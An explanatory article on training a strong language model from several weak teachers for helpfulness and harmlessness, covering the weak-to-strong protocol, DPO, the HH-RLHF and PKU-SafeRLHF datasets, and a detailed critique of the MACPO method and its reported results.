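# Training a strong model from several weak teachers to be helpful and harmless

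## What does training a strong model from several weak teachers involve?

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Pretraining alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers fine-tune it with a much shorter round of training on examples of good answers or on judgments about which of two answers is better. People usually supply those judgments, but in weak-to-strong training a smaller or less capable model supplies them instead. Researchers call that model the weak teacher and the more capable model that trains on its output the strong student.

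Training with several weak teachers also requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines the teachers' outputs into one training signal. The simplest is a majority vote. Whether a vote makes sense depends on why there are several teachers. They may all judge the same quality and make different mistakes, or they may divide the work. Dividing the work is a natural choice for assistants, because developers want their answers to be both helpful (doing what the user asked, and doing it well) and harmless (neither injuring anyone nor helping someone who means to).

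### The weak-to-strong protocol

The set-up dates from December 2023, when Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, described it at OpenAI. Human feedback works as a training signal only while people can tell good behaviour from bad. A future model might write a million lines of code that no person could check. Nobody could run an experiment with such a model, so the OpenAI team built an analogy, in which a small model stood in for the human supervisor and a larger one for the model that outgrows its supervisor. They proceeded in three steps:

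1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for some task. This was the weak teacher.
2. They had the teacher label a held-out set of examples, which it had not trained on, and fine-tuned the strong student on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this result the strong ceiling.

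Their measure of success, the performance gap recovered, is the student's gain over its teacher divided by the distance between the teacher and the ceiling, so a student that merely copied its teacher would score zero. If a teacher scores 60%, its student 65% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Burns and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-4 family, and the students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language-classification benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Reward modelling is the task in the study closest to teaching helpfulness and harmlessness, so the original evidence is least encouraging where several teachers might be wanted.

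Part of the trouble was that the student learned to imitate its teacher's errors. When the gap between the two was large, the student's accuracy on the true labels rose early in training and then fell, within a single pass through the data. An extra loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions raised the typical recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap. However, no method in the study worked in every setting, and reward modelling stayed far below its ceiling. Burns and colleagues also listed ways their analogy makes the method look better than it should. For example, their strong models had already seen human-level work in pretraining, but no superhuman model will have had similar exposure to superhuman work.

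Why should a student beat its teacher at all? Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result for a simplified case, the prediction of a number under squared error:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The misfit is the student's remaining disagreement with the labels on which it trained. The proof assumes that the functions the student could learn form a convex set containing the truth. Training on the teacher's labels then moves the student to the function in that set nearest the teacher, and a version of Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality. The part of the teacher's labels that the student cannot reproduce is error, so the student improves by not learning it. Fine-tuning a whole language model on preferences does not meet these conditions, so the result can guide that case but does not guarantee a gain. *The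 Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the result to losses that compare output distributions, and adds bounds for classification that trace the main limits to the teacher and the training objective. According to that analysis, the teacher has to generalise well and be well calibrated (its confidence has to match how often it is right), and the student should not train for too long. The limit on training time agrees with the rise and fall that Burns and colleagues observed.

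### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Most of the work on helpfulness and harmlessness uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt, with one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. A weak teacher can produce a pair by judging two existing answers, as in the reward-modelling experiments above, or by writing an answer that becomes the preferred half. *MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses the second method.

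Older methods first fit a reward model to the pairs (a model that gives any answer a numerical score) and then use reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a score for each answer y, which they read off the model in training:

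$$s(y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training then minimises a loss that compares the scores of the two answers in each pair:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer ("w" for win) and y_l the rejected one ("l" for lose). 𝒟 is the set of preference pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, assigns to answer y given prompt x. π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model from before preference training. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant β controls how far the model may drift from the reference. With a larger β, a smaller shift in probabilities is enough to lower the loss.

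The formula rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which each answer has a hidden score and the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between their scores. Rafailov and colleagues showed that s(y) can serve as this score. The full expression for the score has another term that takes a great deal of computation, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

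Before training, the model is identical to its reference, so both answers score zero, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference between the two scores is then about 0.69, σ of that difference is two thirds, and the loss drops to about 0.41.

Two features of DPO matter when the labels come from weak teachers. First, the more strongly the model disagrees with a label, the larger the update. This is efficient when the label is right, but it means that a weak teacher's wrong labels cause the largest updates on pairs the student already ranks correctly. Second, the standard loss ignores who judged a pair and how sure they were. If five teachers split three to two, the aggregation rule must turn their votes into either one ordered pair or several contradictory copies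 of it.

### HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF

Most of the data comes from two public datasets. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the first, HH-RLHF, at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For the helpful subset, crowdworkers asked a model for help with text-based tasks and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For the harmless subset, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the *more harmful* reply, so the other reply counts as the better one. The three rounds of collection produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. The team's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so even the "correct" labels on which a weak teacher first trains are noisy.

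*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes the second dataset, which a group at Peking University built from 44,600 prompts. It contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels (19 categories of harm and three levels of severity) and 166,800 preference comparisons. For some comparisons, annotators ranked the two answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and for others they gave a single overall verdict.

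In HH-RLHF, each pair of answers has one label for one quality, and the two subsets contain different kinds of conversation. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the same pair can have two labels that favor different answers, so a researcher can see the conflict in a single example. Researchers do not always keep those examples. Lyu and colleagues kept only the PKU-SafeRLHF samples whose preferred answer met the safety standard.

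Ji and colleagues found that training on separate labels gave better results than training on single verdicts. Compared with its own starting point, their Llama-2-based model won 94.0% of harmlessness comparisons and 87.4% of helpfulness comparisons after training on separate labels, against 88.6% and 84.3% after training on single verdicts. They also changed the training algorithm between the two conditions, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. The study did not use weak teachers.

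### How the two objectives pull apart

A judge of helpfulness and a judge of harmlessness can rank the same two answers in opposite orders without either making an error. In an invented example, a user asks, "I'm locked out of my flat. How do I open the door without the key?" Answer A explains, step by step, how to pick the lock, and answer B declines and suggests a locksmith. The helpfulness judge prefers A, but the harmlessness judge may well prefer B, since a burglar could have typed the same words. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the tension with a question about how to become a serial killer. The two rankings are also opposite there, but hardly anyone would doubt that harmlessness should prevail. Borderline requests are harder because people disagree about the right balance.

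Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by training preference models (their term for reward models) on mixtures that ran from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, with the total held constant. A model trained on only one kind scored far *below* chance on the other, so it had learned something close to the opposite of what the other kind rewards. This is partly because of how they collected the data. Workers who pick the worst reply show a model what to avoid, but seldom what an excellent reply to a bad request looks like, and some early assistants from the project recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Even so, *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that the same laboratory's earlier assistants were significantly more harmless when trained on both kinds of data than on helpfulness data alone.

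Model size also mattered. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss tenfold, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in a model of 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one of 52 billion. Weak teachers are small by definition, so if the pattern applies to them, they should be worse than their student at meeting both objectives at once, which is a fair argument for giving each teacher only one.

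Students can be compared by plotting each as a point, with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other. One student dominates another if it is at least as good on both qualities and better on one. The helpfulness–harmlessness frontier is the set of results that no other result dominates, so neither quality can improve from there without the other getting worse. In the lock request, going from answer B to answer C moves towards the frontier. C explains what a locksmith will do, what proof of residence to have ready and how to avoid damaging the door, which is much more helpful than B and gives a burglar almost nothing. Going from C to A moves along the frontier, because A is more helpful but somewhat less safe. The frontier depends on the model, dataset and amount of computation, and one favourable point is not enough to show that a method has shifted it.

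### Three arrangements of teachers

Same-objective teachers judge the same quality but differ in their errors. The three weak teachers in MACPO (multi-agent contrastive preference optimization) are of this type. If three teachers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right 70% of the time, no better than a single teacher. The gain from voting therefore depends on how much the teachers' errors overlap, and models that share training data and architecture are likely to share errors.

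When teachers specialise by objective, each judges one quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. If they disagree about the lock request, the disagreement isn't an error that voting can cancel. Someone has to decide how much safety a given amount of help is worth, either by weighting each loss, as Bai and colleagues did, or by setting a limit on harm and maximising help within it, as Dai and colleagues did. The closest weak-to-strong experiment is in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which trained students on 4,000 harmlessness pairs labelled by a weak teacher and 4,000 helpfulness pairs labelled by people. The paper uses the term "conflict tax" for the performance a student loses on one objective in exchange for the other. Only one of the two label sources was a weak model, so the study is indirect evidence about specialist teachers.

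Teachers can also specialize by kind of prompt, so that one might handle medical questions and another code. A mixture of weak experts adds a rule that assigns each example to one teacher, and its characteristic failure is assigning an example to the wrong one. This arrangement does not always avoid the trade-off between help and safety, even though only one teacher judges each pair. If one teacher handles everyday requests and another handles dangerous ones, the balance for the lock question depends on which teacher receives it, and the designer may never notice that it depends on the assignment rule. Teachers that each train on one half of HH-RLHF specialize by both objective and kind of prompt, since the halves differ in both.

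### The right comparison

A student of several teachers will often beat a student of one average teacher. That is weak evidence for combining them, because a designer who has several teachers can find the best one and discard the rest. The student of the combined teachers should instead be compared with the student of the best single teacher, using the same student model, number of training prompts and amount of computation. If computation isn't matched, the combination benefits from extra computation that might have been used for one bigger teacher instead. On the language benchmarks of Burns and colleagues, bigger teachers did let their students recover more of the performance gap.

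The best teacher is the one that produces the best student, and it may not be the most accurate one. By the inequality of Charikar and colleagues, a student's error is at most 0.25 if its teacher has an error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.05, but at most 0.20 if its teacher has an error of 0.32 and a misfit of 0.12. Charikar and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the weak teacher with the smallest difference between error and misfit. They leave open whether an ensemble of teachers could yield a gain close to the sum of the individual misfits.

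When each weak teacher specializes in one objective, it is hard to pick the best one, because a harmlessness specialist will do much worse on helpfulness than a helpfulness specialist, and vice versa. The fair baseline is one weak teacher of the same size trained on both kinds of data, with the mixture tuned as carefully as the weights between the specialists.

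## How does multi-agent contrastive preference optimization work?

Multi-agent contrastive preference optimization, or MACPO, trains one strong student on the answers of several weak teachers, then trains the teachers on the student's answers. Lyu and colleagues presented it at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. The "agents" are language models, and "contrastive" refers to the preference pairs they train on. The three teachers were small open models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, where "B" means billion parameters), and the student was Llama 2 70B. All four were base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants.

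Lyu and colleagues ran the whole procedure separately on the helpful half of HH-RLHF, its harmless half, and PKU-SafeRLHF. Within each run, all three teachers learned the same objective from the same examples and differed only in their base model.

### Eight models before the first round

Each run used 10,000 training examples, split into two halves of 5,000. The first half supplied gold labels, meaning answers that human annotators had preferred. The second half supplied only its prompts, so no model saw the human answers to them. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers:

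1. Each of the three teachers trains on the gold answers in the first half.
2. One teacher answers the prompts in the second half, and the student trains on those answers.
3. Each teacher's base model also trains, as a separate copy, on undesirable answers from the first half. One of these negative teachers then answers the prompts in the second half, and a copy of the student's base model trains on what it wrote.

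That makes eight models: three teachers, a student, and a negative copy of each. Lyu and colleagues trained them with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small update that can be stored separately, so a negative student doesn't require a second full set of 70 billion parameters. The negative copies get no further training and only generate bad answers for the other models to learn to avoid.

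The undesirable behavior depends on the run. Lyu and colleagues write only of "negative behavioral data", which most naturally means the rejected answer in each pair. That would be the less helpful reply in the helpful run and the more harmful reply in the harmless run. The harmless run therefore produces a 70-billion-parameter model deliberately trained to give harmful replies, which a developer would have to guard.

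In the second step, the main text describes the student as starting from the labels of "weak teachers", but the appendix specifies only the first teacher, without identifying which of the three models that is. One teacher has therefore already influenced the student before the main stage, and the other two can influence it only in the rounds that follow.

### One round of training

A round goes through the 5,000 prompts of the second half:

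1. Every teacher writes an answer to each prompt.
2. The student scores the three answers by perplexity, a measure of how improbable it finds a text. The answer with the lowest perplexity becomes the preferred half of a pair.
3. The negative student writes the rejected half.
4. The student trains on these pairs for one pass through the data.
5. The updated student answers each prompt. Every teacher then trains on pairs that combine the student's answer, as the preferred one, with an answer from that teacher's own negative copy.

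Lyu and colleagues ran three rounds. The student goes first because they found it was not yet well aligned with its teacher after the initial fine-tuning. The main text and Algorithm 1 describe the fifth step slightly differently. In the main text, each new generation learns from models of the previous round, but in Algorithm 1 the teachers learn from the student that has just been updated.

Both student and teachers minimise the DPO loss plus a supervised term on the preferred answer, with a weight of 0.2:

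$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} - 0.2\sum_{m}\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,m}\mid x,\,y_{w,<m})$$

Here y_{w,m} is the m-th token of the preferred answer (a token is a word or a piece of one), and y_{w,<m} stands for the tokens before it. The supervised term is there because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two scores. In the last section's example, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected one's cut the loss to about 0.41. The loss would have been the same if the preferred answer's probability had halved and the rejected one's had dropped to an eighth of its original value. A model can therefore lower its DPO loss while becoming less likely to write the preferred answer. The supervised term penalises this, and Lyu and colleagues add that it helps to preserve the format of the answers.

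With β at 0.5, the DPO term initially pushes up the log-probability of the preferred answer with a strength of 0.25, while the supervised term, which has a weight of 0.2, pushes with a strength of 0.2. By the time the loss has reached 0.41, the DPO push has weakened to about 0.17, but the supervised push is still 0.2. The student therefore does much of its learning by imitating whichever answer it selected in step 2, which makes that selection important.

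### Perplexity, and an error in the printed formula

A language model writes an answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to each. For an answer y of n tokens, the standard definition of perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \left(\prod_{m=1}^{n}\frac{1}{P(y_m\mid x,\,y_{<m})}\right)^{1/n}$$

Perplexity is the n-th root of the inverse of the product of the probabilities the model assigns to an answer's n tokens. The root makes long and short answers comparable. A model that chose evenly among ten tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 10. The exponential of the average negative log-probability gives the same number, and *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023), one of the studies on which Lyu and colleagues base their filter, uses this version of the formula.

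Equation 5 of the MACPO paper is different. It has a *sum* of the token probabilities where the product should be, and it doesn't define n:

$$\sqrt[n]{\frac{1}{\sum_{m} P(y_m\mid x,\,y_{<m})}}$$

The conference version contains the same formula, which is almost certainly a misprint. Lyu and colleagues report average perplexities between 9.80 and 12.00, but the printed formula gives a value near 10 only if the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer add up to no more than about a tenth. One easily predicted word would take the sum past that.

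The difference matters to anyone who implements the method from the paper, as an invented case shows. A user in the helpful run writes, "I'm locked out of my flat. What should I do?" Each teacher replies in four words, and for simplicity each word is one token. The student assigns these probabilities:

| Teacher's answer | Token probabilities | Product | Standard perplexity | Printed formula (n = 4) |
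|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask your landlord first | 0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.018 | **2.73** | 0.89 |
| Call a local plumber | 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.01 | 0.00288 | 4.32 | **0.84** |
| Try the back door | 0.05, 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.0024 | 4.52 | 0.93 |

By the standard definition, the student keeps "Ask your landlord first". The second answer sends the locked-out user to a plumber. Its first three words are very plausible, but the student gives the last one a probability of only one in a hundred. That low probability greatly reduces a product but hardly changes a sum, so the printed formula would keep the second answer.

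Suppose the negative student answers, "That's your own problem." The student then trains to prefer the landlord answer over this rude one. After its update, it might write, "Ask your landlord, or call a locksmith." Each of the three teachers, including the one that proposed the plumber, then trains to prefer that sentence over its own negative copy's answer.

### Why unfamiliar good answers and familiar bad ones?

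Lyu and colleagues call an answer familiar to a model if that model generated it, and unfamiliar if another model did. Their principle is to reinforce unfamiliar good behaviour and penalise familiar bad behaviour, each for a different reason.

The first is that Lyu and colleagues expected a student trained repeatedly on its own answers, as in several earlier methods, to degrade. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) had reported that models degrade when each generation learns from the output of the last. Answers from other models give the student something to learn that it would not have written itself.

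It is less clear how far that research applies to MACPO, because researchers don't agree on what collapse means. *Context Collapse* (2026) refers to eight definitions, including any increase in error over training on real data and the loss of rare cases from the tail of the distribution. In the MACPO paper, collapse means that the student's score from a reward model falls from one round to the next. A falling score is a useful warning sign, but it could have other causes, such as too much optimisation against noisy pairs.

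Researchers also disagree about when model collapse happens. According to *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), it occurs mainly when synthetic data replaces earlier data, and a model avoids it if real and synthetic data accumulate. *Position* (2025) likewise concludes that error on real data grows without limit when data is replaced but not when it accumulates. By contrast, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) analyzes a simplified model and finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. It also finds that collapse is worse in bigger models once the synthetic data differs significantly from the real data.

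MACPO replaces its training data instead of accumulating it. Each round generates new pairs, Algorithm 1 carries none over from earlier rounds, and the human answers enter only at the start. Each model does keep its weights between rounds, though, unlike a model that starts afresh with only the new data. Lyu and colleagues cite *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* when they suggest that extra teachers reduce collapse by making the good answers more diverse. But the remedy in that paper is accumulating data, so the claim that adding teachers also helps needs its own evidence.

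The diversity may also decline. After the first round, every teacher has trained on the student's answers to the same 5,000 prompts. When the teachers answer those prompts again, the student gets back a version of its own earlier output, which MACPO still treats as unfamiliar because another model wrote it. The three teachers should also grow more alike, since they all imitate one model. If their errors overlap more with each round, having three of them will help less by the end than at the start. MACPO also improves the teachers, though, which may more than make up for this loss.

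The second half of the principle, penalising familiar bad answers, rests on the hypothesis that teachers and students know different things, so a bad answer from the student's own negative copy should be closer to what the student might say than one from a small teacher. Machine-learning researchers call such examples hard negatives. If the rejected answer is a garbled sentence that only a 7-billion-parameter model would produce, the student can reduce the loss by making that sentence even less likely, but its behaviour barely changes because it was never going to write the sentence. The same update is more useful when the rejected answer is one of the student's own likely failures, such as a fluent but evasive reply, because it makes the student less likely to give an answer that users would have met. Lyu and colleagues tested each half of the principle by removing it, and the student scored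 lower both times.

Lyu and colleagues don't discuss one drawback of this construction. In every pair on which the student trains, a small model wrote the preferred answer and a copy of the student wrote the rejected one, so the student could lower its loss by learning to sound less like Llama 2 70B and more like its teachers. Some of that imitation would be harmless, and the supervised term already encourages it. But a stronger model that learns a weaker model's style may also learn its limits. A fairer test would include some pairs in which both answers come from the same source. Lyu and colleagues do mention a narrower limitation, that they induced bad behaviour only by fine-tuning on bad examples, and they propose adversarial prompts as another method.

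### The student as judge of its teachers

In MACPO, the student selects the teacher answer to which it assigns the highest probability. The teachers do not vote or see one another's answers, and no separate reward model ranks the answers. The student can therefore select one teacher's answer even when the other two disagree with it.

This filter partly suits weak-to-strong training, because the student knows more than its teachers and on many prompts can spot a mistake that all three would miss in each other. The confidence term that Burns and colleagues added to their loss rests on a similar idea. But supervision is most valuable when the student is wrong, and in those cases the filter can remove the correction. If the student expects a mistaken answer and one teacher gives the correct one, the correct answer has the higher perplexity and is dropped. Similarly, a student that tends to comply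 with dangerous requests assigns a lower probability to a careful refusal than to a compliant reply, so it will choose the compliant reply if any teacher offers one.

To illustrate the filter, Lyu and colleagues sampled answers to 100 helpfulness questions, had the student compute their perplexity, and scored them from 0 to 100 with a separate reward model. The Llama 3 teacher's answers had the lowest average perplexity (11.87) and the highest average reward (42.94), followed by Mistral's (11.95 and 42.63) and Llama 2's (12.00 and 42.31). Lower perplexity went with higher reward, as the filter assumes, but the teachers differ by at most 0.13 in perplexity and 0.63 in reward. Each figure is also an average over one model's answers, whereas the filter has to find the best of three answers to a single prompt, and we can't tell from the averages how often it does.

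In the same measurement, the student's own answers had the lowest perplexity, 9.80, but also the lowest reward, 37.96. Low perplexity therefore went with quality only when the teachers' answers were compared with each other. The two parts of the method are in tension, because MACPO turns to the teachers for answers that are unfamiliar to the student, then keeps the one that looks most familiar.

Earlier work on perplexity filters does not resolve this. Lyu and colleagues cite three studies, all about selecting web text for pretraining:

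- Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, selected documents close to high-quality collections such as Wikipedia, so the standard was text that people already trusted. In MACPO the standard is the student.
- *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that keeping the lowest-perplexity text helped models of two sizes on a noisy web collection, but only the larger one on a cleaner collection.
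- Marion and colleagues compared keeping the text with the lowest, middle and highest perplexity. The middle did best, and they concluded that the easiest text may not be suitable for training.

A later example from post-training also suggests that the lowest perplexity is not an established sign of the best training data. To prepare data for a code-completion model, *SynthCoder* (2025) discards the 5% of examples with the highest perplexity, which are more often wrong, and the 5% with the lowest, on the grounds that the model has already mastered them. This evidence doesn't refute the filter in MACPO, which picks among three answers to one prompt and doesn't rank a whole collection. The filter has no threshold, though, so if all three answers are bad, one still becomes the preferred half of a pair. Even so, Lyu and colleagues found that the filter gave better students than a random choice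 among the teachers.

The algorithm doesn't assign one teacher to helpfulness and another to harmlessness. A designer could use specialists as the three teachers, but the perplexity filter would then settle conflicts between the objectives arbitrarily. If a user asks for help opening a locked door without the key, a helpfulness specialist might explain how to pick the lock while a harmlessness specialist declines. The student would keep whichever answer it was more likely to have given, regardless of the value of the help or the risk of a burglary. Since the first student trains on only one teacher's answers, the balance could even depend on which specialist the designer listed first. Each run used one dataset, so the helpful and harmless results on HH-RLHF come from different students, neither of which had to balance the two objectives.

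### What a round costs

All the experiments ran on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. In Appendix E, Lyu and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model takes about five minutes to answer the held-out prompts and the 70-billion-parameter student takes about two hours. By their count, each round takes roughly two and a quarter hours, because it needs one set of answers from each of three teachers and one from the student. Most of the rival methods they tested need two sets from the large model, which takes about four hours.

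That count leaves out the negative copies, one of which is as large as the student. The copies never change, so they could generate their answers once, which would add about two and a quarter hours to the whole run. Generation would then take about nine hours over three rounds, compared with twelve for a method that samples the large model twice per round. However, Algorithm 1 puts this sampling inside the loop. If it were run exactly as written, generation would take four and a half hours per round, making MACPO slightly slower than such a method. These estimates exclude the initial fine-tuning of eight models, the perplexity scoring and the training updates.

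On either count, the student takes up nearly all of the generation time. Going from one teacher to three adds about ten minutes per round, or twenty if the two extra negative copies also write new answers each time.

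## How much did extra teachers help in the MACPO experiments?

Adding teachers took few extra resources in MACPO, so even a modest benefit would justify them. Lyu and colleagues report that with three teachers the student was still improving in the third round of training, whereas with one it had begun to get worse. The size and cause of this benefit are much less clear, because going from one teacher to three changed several things at once. The teachers also all had the same objective, so the experiments can't show whether specialists in helpfulness and harmlessness would do better than one generalist.

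### The tests

Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B taught Llama 2 70B in three separate runs of 10,000 training examples each. Lyu and colleagues then tested the students on held-out prompts, 2,000 from each half of HH-RLHF and 1,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF.

Their main measure was the average score from OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model*, an open model that gives each answer a single number. They passed that number through the logistic function and multiplied by 100, so a raw score of zero becomes 50. If the reward model was trained on pairs of answers in the usual way, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that an answer scoring 60 should beat one scoring 50 in 60% of comparisons.

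Lyu and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare MACPO's answers with those of each rival method on 100 prompts from each test set. GPT-4o judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because language models often favour an answer for its position. If it chose MACPO once and the rival once, the pair counted as a tie. People with undergraduate degrees also compared MACPO with three of the rivals on 100 prompts per test set. The paper does not report how many people judged the answers or how often they agreed.

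### MACPO against other methods

The rivals differ mainly in where their training data comes from. Each self-alignment method appears here at its best round.

| Method | Source of the training signal | HH helpful | HH harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | Weak answers, imitated directly | 38.30 | 58.49 | 51.44 | 49.41 |
| Confidence loss | Weak answers mixed with the student's own | 37.09 | 59.29 | 50.83 | 49.07 |
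| SPIN, round 1 | Weak answers preferred to the student's own | 40.71 | 58.63 | 55.52 | 51.62 |
| RLAIF | The Llama 2 teacher scores candidate answers | 45.26 | 56.37 | 59.21 | 53.61 |
| RLCD | The untrained 70B model answers under good and bad prompts | 52.77 | 59.23 | 53.77 | 55.26 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | The student scores its own answers | 51.79 | 57.77 | 60.14 | 56.57 |
| MACPO, round 1 | Three teachers, with the perplexity filter | 58.06 | 59.20 | 61.16 | 59.47 |
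| MACPO, round 2 | As above | 69.08 | 69.55 | 63.43 | 67.35 |
| MACPO, round 3 | As above | 69.81 | 70.25 | 63.49 | **67.85** |

MACPO's final score was 11 points higher than that of the best self-rewarding round. If we treat each average as the score of one typical answer, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the MACPO student's answer would win about 62% of comparisons scored by the reward model.

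GPT-4o and the human judges both favored MACPO in every comparison, and its lead was always statistically significant, even with a small sample of 100 prompts. Against self-rewarding on the helpful prompts, GPT-4o gave MACPO 77 wins and 10 losses, and the human judges gave it 80 wins and 11 losses. The closest human result was against RLCD on the harmless prompts, where MACPO won 50, tied 27 and lost 23.

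Very little of MACPO's lead over RLCD on the helpful prompts of HH-RLHF carried over to MT-Bench, a general test of writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding that GPT-4 marks out of ten. The student from MACPO's helpful run scored 4.63, against 4.59 for RLCD and 2.11 for naive fine-tuning.

The comparisons in the table don't measure how much the extra teachers helped, because MACPO differs from the other methods in more than its number of teachers. RLAIF took its judgments from one weak teacher, while RLCD and self-rewarding generated and labelled their pairs with the 70-billion-parameter model. None of the other methods combined the answers of all three teachers by a simpler rule or retrained its teachers between rounds.

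### One, two and three teachers

Lyu and colleagues tested this directly by training the student with one, two or three teachers. With one teacher, the student's reward began to fall after the second round on all three datasets, while with three it rose through the third round and ended higher. They plotted these results but did not list the scores for one and two teachers, so the closest available figures are the three-teacher student's gains in the third round, when the one-teacher student declined. It gained 0.73 points on the helpful prompts, 0.70 on the harmless ones and 0.06 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

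These gains are small, and each comes from a single run, so a change of 0.06 could easily be noise. Lyu and colleagues describe the benefit as more rounds of improvement without collapse, but they stopped at three rounds, so they demonstrated only one more round. The three-teacher student had nearly levelled off by then and might have declined in a fourth.

GPT-4o and the human judges never compared a student trained by three teachers with a student trained by one, so the claim about the number of teachers is based entirely on the reward model's scores.

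Even if the gain is real, several explanations fit it:

- **More candidates.** Three teachers supply three answers to each prompt, and picking the best of three usually beats taking the only one available.
- **The filter.** With a single teacher there is nothing to choose between, so MACPO drops the perplexity filter. The one-teacher run therefore lacks a part of the method that the three-teacher run has.
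- **A better teacher.** Lyu and colleagues don't specify which model served as the single teacher. If it was Llama 2 7B, adding Llama 3 8B might have helped because Llama 3 is the better model.
- **Diversity.** Models with different training may make different mistakes, which is the explanation that Lyu and colleagues favour.

One experiment would separate the first two explanations from the last. A single teacher would write three answers to each prompt, and the student would filter them as usual, which would take about as much compute as using three teachers. If the student did just as well, diversity between base models would not explain the gain. Running the experiment once with each of the three models would also identify the best single teacher, which is the baseline that matters to a designer. Lyu and colleagues report neither experiment.

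### Removing the perplexity filter

One ablation (a run with a part of the method removed) does bear on the cause. Lyu and colleagues kept all three teachers but replaced the perplexity filter with a random choice among their answers. The final average fell from 67.85 to 64.50. The filter's contribution, in reward points, varied a great deal by round and dataset:

| Gain from the filter over a random choice | HH helpful | HH harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | Average |
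|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | +9.01 | +0.04 | +3.31 | +4.12 |
| Round 2 | +1.34 | +6.59 | +0.25 | +2.72 |
| Round 3 | +1.92 | +7.76 | +0.37 | +3.35 |

The average obscures opposite trends in the helpful and harmless runs. In the helpful run, the filter helped at first, but the student with random answers later nearly caught up. In the harmless run, the filter made no difference in the first round but a large one by the third. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it made almost no difference after the first round. It is hard to think of a single mechanism that would explain all these patterns, and repeated runs might show that some of them are noise.

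The run without the filter also complicates the argument from diversity. It had the same three teachers, yet its average fell from 64.63 in the second round to 64.50 in the third, with slight drops in the harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF scores. The one-teacher student also began to decline in the third round. If diversity alone kept a student improving, the three-teacher student should have kept improving even without the filter. The drop is tiny, so it is only a hint that selection was the reason full MACPO held up in the third round.

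But most of the gain did not depend on the filter. The student went from 49.41 after naive fine-tuning to 64.50 with randomly chosen answers, about four-fifths of the total improvement. That part must come from the rest of the procedure, whether the number of teachers, the negative examples or the retraining of the teachers.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the filter's 3.35 points correspond to a preference of about 54 to 46. Even with no ties, a panel would need roughly 1,200 prompts to detect a preference that small reliably. The comparisons used 100 prompts, which was enough to distinguish MACPO from its rivals but would have been far too few to tell versions of MACPO apart.

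### The filter as a measure of quality

In the 100-question measurement from the last section, the student's own answers had the lowest perplexity but also the lowest reward, 37.96. That is close to the 38.30 that naive fine-tuning scored on the full test set, so Lyu and colleagues probably took the measurement before the first round. If so, the strong model began with less helpful answers than its weak teachers, at least according to the reward model, whereas in the usual weak-to-strong result the student outperforms its teacher. The model choosing among the three answers was therefore the worst of the four models at producing them.

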